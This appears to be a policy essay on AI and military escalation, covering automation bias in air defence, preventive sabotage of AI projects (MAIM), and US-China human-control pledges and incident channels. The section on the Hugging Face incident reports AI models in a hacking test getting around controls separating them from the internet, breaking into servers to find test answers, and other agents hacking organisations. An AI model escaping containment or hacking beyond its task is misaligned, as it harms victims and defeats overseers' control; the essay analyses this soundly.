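Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire two missiles. The airliner was 9 miles away, so at its real speed it could have reached the ship in 70 to 80 seconds. Rogers was also in the middle of a gun battle. The inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers, but the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew.

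Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Rogers never received the "clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Rogers needed evidence to hold his fire, which is understandable in a captain defending his ship, but it meant that confusion led to a launch. The crew of a nearby American ship, the *Sides*, correctly judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

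Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Press accounts of the inquiry support only the narrower claim that the system's data were correct and the crew misinterpreted them. In both versions, the people in the loop made the mistake. An automatic rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code would have spared the plane, although an attacker could have copied the code.

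### The Patriot crews trusted the wrong data

In Iraq in 2003, human operators failed to correct mistakes made by the Patriot, an American system designed to shoot down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and on 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. FlightGlobal reports that the batteries had wrongly identified both aircraft as hostile. In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar.

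The operators' screens displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon gives an operator little reason to doubt the computer's conclusion. The system also exchanged coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them, but those signals were part of what failed.

Short-range ballistic missiles arrive within minutes, so Patriot crews had good reason to rely on automation against them. Crews often have more time to check an aircraft, but they had little preparation for doing so. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade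 of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the board also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

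Chatham House describes the Patriot operators as in the loop, but the board's complaint about autonomy suggests they were closer to on the loop. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. With less automation, the crews would have been slower and might have missed some of them.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

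Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to accept it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

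People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little become overconfident, while those who know more have learned what can go wrong.

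This reading is plausible, but changing an answer does not necessarily show bias, because the advice was often correct. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance.

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

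| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row is more useful for judging a human check because it shows how often people accepted an error when there was one. Cadets accepted errors less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with a poorly tested one. For the public, the difference was negligible.

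Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 rounds they analysed for the cadets is about the number expected without that filter (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524). If the filter was not applied, many of the participants counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

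The lower rate of automation bias is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The surveys took place three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time. The cadets were also students rather than experienced officers, and none of them was under fire. The test couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine gave no alert.

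Horowitz (2026) expects experience with AI to make automation bias less likely, but more reliable machines could make it more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A warning system that had been right for ten years could therefore be safer overall and still leave its operators less prepared for an error.

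### When approval is a real check

An army can make time for careful review of targets by adding staff, but more staff can't give a president extra minutes before a missile lands. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, roughly what American and Israeli forces struck on the first day of the Iran war, and 1 per cent are wrong. Reviewers who catch nine errors in ten would let through one mistaken strike a day, compared with ten if they approved everything. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

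Time helps little without independent information. In 1979 officers got it from the raw sensor data. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective way to reduce automation bias is to make people verify the machine's output for themselves. An explanation from the machine is a poor substitute, and can increase misplaced trust if it is too simple or too hard to follow. More output may not help either. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

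A reviewer also needs to be able to consider options that aren't on the screen. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that commanders under pressure will choose from menus written by algorithms, which may leave out creative responses. Such a menu could easily have omitted Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Training should include cases where the automated system is wrong, so that operators practise rejecting its advice. The Patriot crews had practised mainly for the threat that their automation handled best.

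Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse, and the strike must not go ahead unless the reviewer approves it. In Russia's current warning system, an operator can object to an alarm but cannot stop it. An American president has complete authority to refuse a launch, but has little time and little independent evidence.

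## Could the race to build advanced AI itself set off a crisis?

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI has a reason to attack before the lead is complete. Strategists call this a preventive attack, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme, so the case for this danger relies on theory and comparisons with nuclear history. A crisis could also begin if an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, broke into foreign computers without orders. The evidence for part of this second route is firmer.

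### The motive to act early

Leading AI companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at a broad range of tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely and designs its own successors. The first country to achieve this might invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including some that defeat a nuclear deterrent.

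That country could promise not to exploit its lead, but others would have little reason to believe it. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that an agreement works only if breaking it would leave a state worse off, and thinks advanced AI makes this problem especially severe. A state far stronger than all the others would have little to fear from breaking its promise.

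Suppose *L* is the harm a state expects from a rival's decisive lead, *q* the chance that the rival will otherwise get one and use it, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *c* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is then the cheaper choice when

*c* < *s* × *q* × *L*

If *L* is 100, *c* is 20 and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, leaders would attack if they thought the danger more than 40 per cent likely. If the attack had only a 25 per cent chance of working, the threshold would be 80 per cent. If possible nuclear retaliation raised *c* to 60, even an attack with a 50 per cent chance of working would not be worth it, however likely they thought the danger. The motive to attack therefore depends on how likely sabotage is to work as well as on how likely leaders think the danger is.

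Some specialists think *L* is much smaller than AI companies suggest. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence, because nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence in real conditions, and a country whose missiles could not get through might smuggle bombs in. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be very hard to conquer or coerce.

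Karl Mueller of RAND replies in effect that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. He advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell AGI's military value, though companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. China might let the Americans build AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use, in which case wrecking American laboratories would be self-defeating.

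Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios and consider war unlikely in all of them. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, while a state that was behind would have to act on a guess.

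### Cuba, nuclear programmes and software

In October 1962 most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, partly because some were not yet ready to fire. An AI race could produce the same feeling that time is running out. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are another precedent. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, when neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union sounded out Washington about attacking nuclear sites in China, which already had some weapons, but did not go ahead. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, so the Soviet case is probably the better guide to how they would treat each other's AI projects.

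AI differs from missiles and reactors in ways that make a preventive attack harder to time and less likely to work.

| | Missiles in Cuba | A nuclear programme | An advanced AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can observe | Missiles and launch sites | Reactors and enrichment plants, unless hidden | Data centres and chips, but not new algorithms |
| When it is complete | When the missiles can fire | When there is a working bomb | No agreed point |
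| What might survive an attack | A few missiles | Expertise and hidden equipment | Expertise and copies of the software |

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how misleading the visible signs can be. In January 2025 it released a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. A model can also become more capable after training, as developers find better ways to use it, so even its makers may not know when it has become dangerous.

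A stolen or backed-up copy of an AI model is of little use without hardware to run it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Destroying enough of these data centres would slow a project even if every copy of its software survived.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that because every power can expect this, each has a reason not to make one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

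The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, though "prevention" would be more accurate, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, giving the rival chances to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to forestall smarter-than-human AI, examines whether the main kinds of attack would work. The table combines the paper's objections with one that AI Frontiers makes about espionage.

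| Step | What a state would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how far the rival has got | The same access can be used to steal the rival's AI |
| Covert sabotage | Spoil the training of a model | Developers can return to an earlier saved version |
| Open cyberattack | Damage computing hardware | The hardware varies, and operators can cut the power |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres | There are many sites, and the victim may strike back |
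| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | This is close to ordinary war |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to explain these steps to one another in advance, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they might make leaders more willing to order one.

### Would it deter anyone?

Critics doubt that governments could agree on a red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line: a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks has suggested setting the line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing the next generation. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a country could approach it gradually, automating a little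 more research each month without ever doing anything that clearly justified an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that line. This is a good argument against demanding precision, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a failed power grid, while a laboratory that moves from 80 to 90 per cent automation may look the same from outside.

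Poor visibility could therefore lead to attacks on harmless projects. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare sabotage, when China is only expanding its cloud computing. Suppose a country has twenty large AI projects, one of them dangerous, and foreign intelligence correctly classifies each project 90 per cent of the time. It would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous project, but it would also flag an average of 1.9 of the nineteen harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

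Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for getting them circular, because states are supposed to threaten sabotage to win access, yet need access to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any AI race, and that rivals under pressure would come to prefer inspections to panic. They are right that MAIM does not create the uncertainty, but a government with a prepared sabotage plan may act on a mistaken report that a government without one would have spent weeks checking.

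Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the most dangerous period is the one in which nobody knows how close a rival is to advanced AI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects speed to make companies and governments take less care over safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and rivals who fear sabotage have good reason to keep their progress secret.

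The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, and the other side would have to threaten something worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to, the reciprocal fear that Schelling described in 1958.

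Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They argue that graduated sabotage makes this less likely, because it shows growing alarm, forces the rival to spend money on protection and reveals whether the rival intends to continue regardless. Tabletop exercises described by MIRI offer a little evidence for a milder outcome. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. However, the exercises were few, and the players faced no real risk of war.

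RAND researchers have called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. Each side could believe its own description, as in Jervis's security dilemma. A government that builds AI for medicine and defence will see an attack on its data centres as unprovoked, regardless of what its rival feared.

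Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. Resilience measures such as backup data centres threaten nobody, but they also weaken MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable.

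### When nobody ordered the intrusion

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would work even if victims could not tell who had sabotaged them. But governments that expect secret sabotage may mistake an accident for it. In July 2026, AI agents carried out a serious intrusion that no government or company had ordered.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls that separated them from the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that they were looking for answers to the test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging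 Face's servers.

Finding out who was responsible took a week. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking to 9–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was involved. It had already informed law enforcement. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* shows that OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

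Anthropic also said that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Axios reports a similar admission by Meta. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. CNAS (2026) warns that companies may not report every incident they find.

All of that is documented, but the rest is inference, because there is no known case of a government mistaking such an intrusion for a state's attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that the developer and the victim were both American. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory during a crisis over Taiwan, investigators would have found an outsider collecting passwords and internal data, which is how deliberate sabotage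 might begin. Washington could honestly have denied involvement, but a guilty government would also have denied it. OpenAI could have denied involvement too, and for a week it would have believed its denial even though it was false.

Real AI cyberattacks would make it harder to believe that an AI had merely escaped from a test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a China-linked group using Claude, and reports that Anthropic was helping an American intelligence agency use a powerful model for offensive hacking. It warns that agents sent against real targets could go further than their operators intended and provoke a military confrontation. That would be inadvertent escalation, whereas escalation caused by an escape from a test would be accidental.

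An accident like this may well stop short of war, because data theft doesn't kill anyone and the victim has days to investigate. AI can also speed up the investigation. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, after American models had refused because the material looked like hacking. The analysis showed what the intruder had done but didn't identify who had sent it. To prove that an intrusion was an accident, a developer might have to show a rival government its internal records, including details of an unreleased model. And governments can use a channel for AI incidents, such as the one Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026, to explain an accident only after the developer has recognised the agent as its own.

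## Which agreements and procedures slow escalation, and do they fit AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union responded to Cold War scares with locks on nuclear weapons, hotlines and rules of conduct. These helped most when each side could see whether the other was complying, or when a state had its own reasons to comply. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made pledges about AI, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But outsiders can't check what a government's military software does, and no two governments have agreed on what "human control" means.

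### What followed the earlier scares

| Measure | Problem it answered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic locks on American warheads, from 1962 | Someone holding a weapon might use it without permission | A code from higher command before anyone can arm the weapon |
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages in the Cuban crisis | A link that always works, and prompt delivery to the head of government |
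| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | A malfunction or unauthorised act could look like an attack | Better safeguards, immediate notice of dangerous incidents, and advance notice of test missiles flying towards the other country |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions and mock attacks between warships | Keeping clear of the other navy's formations, not aiming weapons at its ships, and meeting every year |
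| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | The 1971 rule left out many launches | At least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine missile |

President Kennedy ordered the code locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with only a light American guard. He didn't need a treaty, because the United States benefited from the locks whatever the Soviet Union did. But a lock can also delay a launch, so a force that values speed has a reason to weaken it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denied it.

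### The hotline in use

In 1962 Washington took more than 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's messages, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders four years earlier. When the two governments built one, they chose a teleprinter because they feared that a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

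*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the first crisis in which leaders used the hotline, the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. The hotline worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack at once, and Kosygin passed the news to Egypt. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history, credits the hotline with preventing misunderstandings about American fleet movements during the war.

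Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten that the Soviet Union would take the necessary action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson's side made no counter-threat and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, partly because it is faster than the diplomacy and government procedures around it. On 6 June the Soviet government took ten hours to send a message it had already agreed on. On 10 June a KGB officer was supposed to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but his lunch with an American official came too late to affect the exchange.

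A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. Washington and Beijing have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their armed forces since 2008, according to the legal website Lawfare. The leaders' line was meant for military accidents, but Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that American calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

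### Warships, accidents and missile tests

In May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet warships collided twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 agreement set rules for such encounters. It also barred pilots from making mock attacks on ships or dropping objects near them, which is roughly what the American plane did to the submarine B-59 in 1962. The two navies met every year to review their complaints, even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s. The agreement did less to prevent deliberate collisions, such as the one in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

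The 1971 agreement was meant to stop a technical malfunction, human failure or misinterpreted incident from leading to nuclear war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. PNND, a network of legislators who work for disarmament, says the events each side must report include unidentified objects on warning systems, if they create a risk of nuclear war, and unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. The false alarm of November 1979 fits these categories badly, because NORAD's software showed an attack when the sensors had detected no object.

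Advance notice of launches addresses the alarm that missile exercises can cause. In March 1980, the United States convened a threat assessment conference because a missile launched in a Soviet exercise seemed to be on an unusual path. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains that agreements before 1988 covered only some launches. Under the 1988 agreement, Washington would have known about the launch a day ahead. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987.

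Launch notices fail if they don't reach the radar operators, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Norway was also not a party to the American-Soviet agreements.

### Seven pledges

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements about keeping humans in control from seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

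| State | Pledge | Does it cover information given to leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Only through a 2024 summit text it endorsed |
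| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |

The American pledge began as a minor addition to a policy document. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested it at the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks it got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because officials had more important things to argue about. It is easy to promise not to do something nobody plans to do, but the promise may become useful if the temptation grows.

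American law is narrower than the American pledge. In a defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's nuclear decisions. This declaration covers the steps after the president decides, but not software that shapes the decision.

In 2024, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on military AI, and governments then sent in comments. Pakistan urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse "meaningful human control" over the use of nuclear weapons. Russia accepted human control as an important limit but objected to putting that phrase in international agreements, because international law doesn't define it. Russia is right that the phrase is undefined, though the objection is also convenient for a government that wants to avoid limits.

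### Washington and Beijing

China's 2024 pledge followed five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Brookings. Official talks in Geneva that year went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

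That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House published a sentence to this effect and a Chinese government summary echoed it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on it, considers it a win but wouldn't call it an agreement. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond what either president promised.

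The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being part of trade talks gives the dialogue a regular venue, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

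Later that month Trump and Xi agreed on a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two countries had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

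The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a truck to attack, but the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

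Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November, but by early December there seemed to be no public report that it had happened.

### What software hides

A country that receives notice of a missile launch can check it, because the heat and light of the launch are visible from space. A captain can see whether another ship is aiming its guns. Countries have no comparable way to check how another military uses software. Officers in one command post might study the raw sensor data while officers in another approve whatever the screen recommends, and the two posts could look identical from outside. Even an inspector who was allowed to examine the program would not know whether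 the operators had installed a different version the next day.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states recognise how hard it is to verify limits on AI, and that they manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves.

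"Human control" can also mean very different things. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a single option, the destruction of China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find the individual launchers and choose which to attack and when. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that once a nuclear war had begun, AI would make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. If governments share his view, their pledges may cover only the start of a nuclear war.

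The largest gap in these pledges is decision-support systems. Jensen and colleagues note that language models could shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if every state keeps its pledge. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI is "now integral" to the command's work, including its analysis of large amounts of data. The American, British and French pledges require human involvement in "informing" decisions, but an analyst who forwards a machine's assessment unchanged might satisfy them.

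Most pledges also leave out conventional weapons. Brookings argues that the ban on AI starting a nuclear war should extend to conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, because Kennedy's advisers proposed such a strike during the Cuban crisis. Extending the ban would close a gap, but it would restrict the operations in which armed forces are most eager to use AI.

### Making a channel work

The planned incident channel suits AI better than the pledges do, because governments would have to explain events but would not have to open their software. The Hugging Face incident had an American victim, but a similar one has since affected a foreign government. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

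Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

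A high threshold like Chan's would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it could miss the incident most likely to cause a crisis. An agent that quietly copied passwords from a military network would do no physical harm, but the victim might see the theft as preparation for an attack. The 1971 agreement used a better test, which was whether an event could create a risk of nuclear war.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes as its model the two countries' existing talks on safety at sea, which have lasted because they are regular and narrow. China still cancelled a round in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The September summit also produced a promise, separate from the AI channel, to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to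 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Rules for the machines, and objections to them

CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that the United States and China test any AI used in nuclear, military or crisis decision support for biases towards escalation or against particular countries before deploying it. They would not have to share source code or secret data. The tests are practical, and each government would benefit from running them even if the other cheated. They would do much less to reassure a rival, because a government could publish whichever results it liked. GPT-5.2, for example, looked peaceful in some tests and launched every time in others.

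The Arms Control Association wants the main nuclear powers to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Those actions are hard to define in software because one navy may consider sinking a submarine routine while the other sees it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent, as Posen warned about the Barents Sea.

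Armed forces may object that such checks would slow them down. In Blair's timetable for a missile attack, an American president has about seven minutes to decide. If officers had to spend five minutes comparing an AI assessment with the raw data before briefing the president, two minutes would be left. The Arms Control Association's answer is to stop planning for prompt retaliation, so that nobody needs to decide in seven minutes. But that would first require settling the old argument over launch on warning, and its supporters are unlikely to give it up just to allow time for checking AI assessments.

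The pressure for speed is stronger in conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can act faster than their opponents. He still favours clear limits, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. McGuire doubts that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is militarily viable.

Critics have a good case against relying on a rival's unverifiable promises in a crisis, but a weaker one against making such promises at all. The United States locked its warheads without checking whether the Soviet Union had done the same, because an unauthorised launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Governments have equally selfish reasons to stop faulty software from starting a war.

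McGuire is open to one limit that would be somewhat easier to observe, a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Other countries could see whether a state was building uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, even if they couldn't tell how much control was left to software. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that American officials already regard as an accident risk, would be an obstacle to such a ban.
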